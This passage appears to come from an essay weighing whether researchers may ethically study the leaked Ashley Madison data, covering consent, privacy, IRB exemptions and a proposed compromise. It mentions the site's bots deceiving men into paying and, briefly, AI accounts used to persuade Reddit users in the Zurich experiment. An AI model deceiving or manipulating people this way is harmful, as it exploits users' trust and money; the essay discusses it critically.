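The Ashley Madison leak contains data, such as payments by men who had received messages from bots, that no ethics committee would let anyone collect today. Its use in research is disputed, and the objections are serious. The customers didn't agree to the hack or to any later study, and exposure could end a marriage or a career. Each use keeps the material in circulation and may reward the hackers. Researchers also can't ask the company to explain an ambiguous database column, which led Newitz to mistake bot activity for human activity.

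On the other hand, the data are already public, and ignoring them doesn't make them private again. The company had little reason to publish evidence of its own deception, so refusing to study the data protects the company as well as its customers. Those customers might want to know how many of them had paid because of the bots.

Jaidka and Ahmed made a similar argument when they analysed the comments from the Zurich experiment. They thought ignoring such episodes would leave people debating AI persuasion in the abstract. But Reddit had authorised the release of those comments, and the archive contained only what the AI accounts had written. Nobody authorised the Ashley Madison leak, which is full of information about real people.

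The objections are stronger for some parts of the leak than for others. The Canadian sales charts came from executives' emails and show monthly totals, so reading them exposes no customer. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) matched named police officers, financial advisers and executives to the leaked payment records to see whether users of the site were more likely to commit misconduct at work. Even if they published only averages, they had to look up who had paid to seek an affair. A study of the bots could leave out names, but it would still need individual payment histories, which can be enough to identify people.

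Ordinary ethics review may not settle the matter, because US rules exempt much research on publicly available information. Researchers who use public posts often don't mention review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined contained a term such as "institutional review board". For the leak, a sensible compromise would be to use the company's own emails, code and sales totals freely, but to use customers' records only if an independent body holds them and releases only totals.
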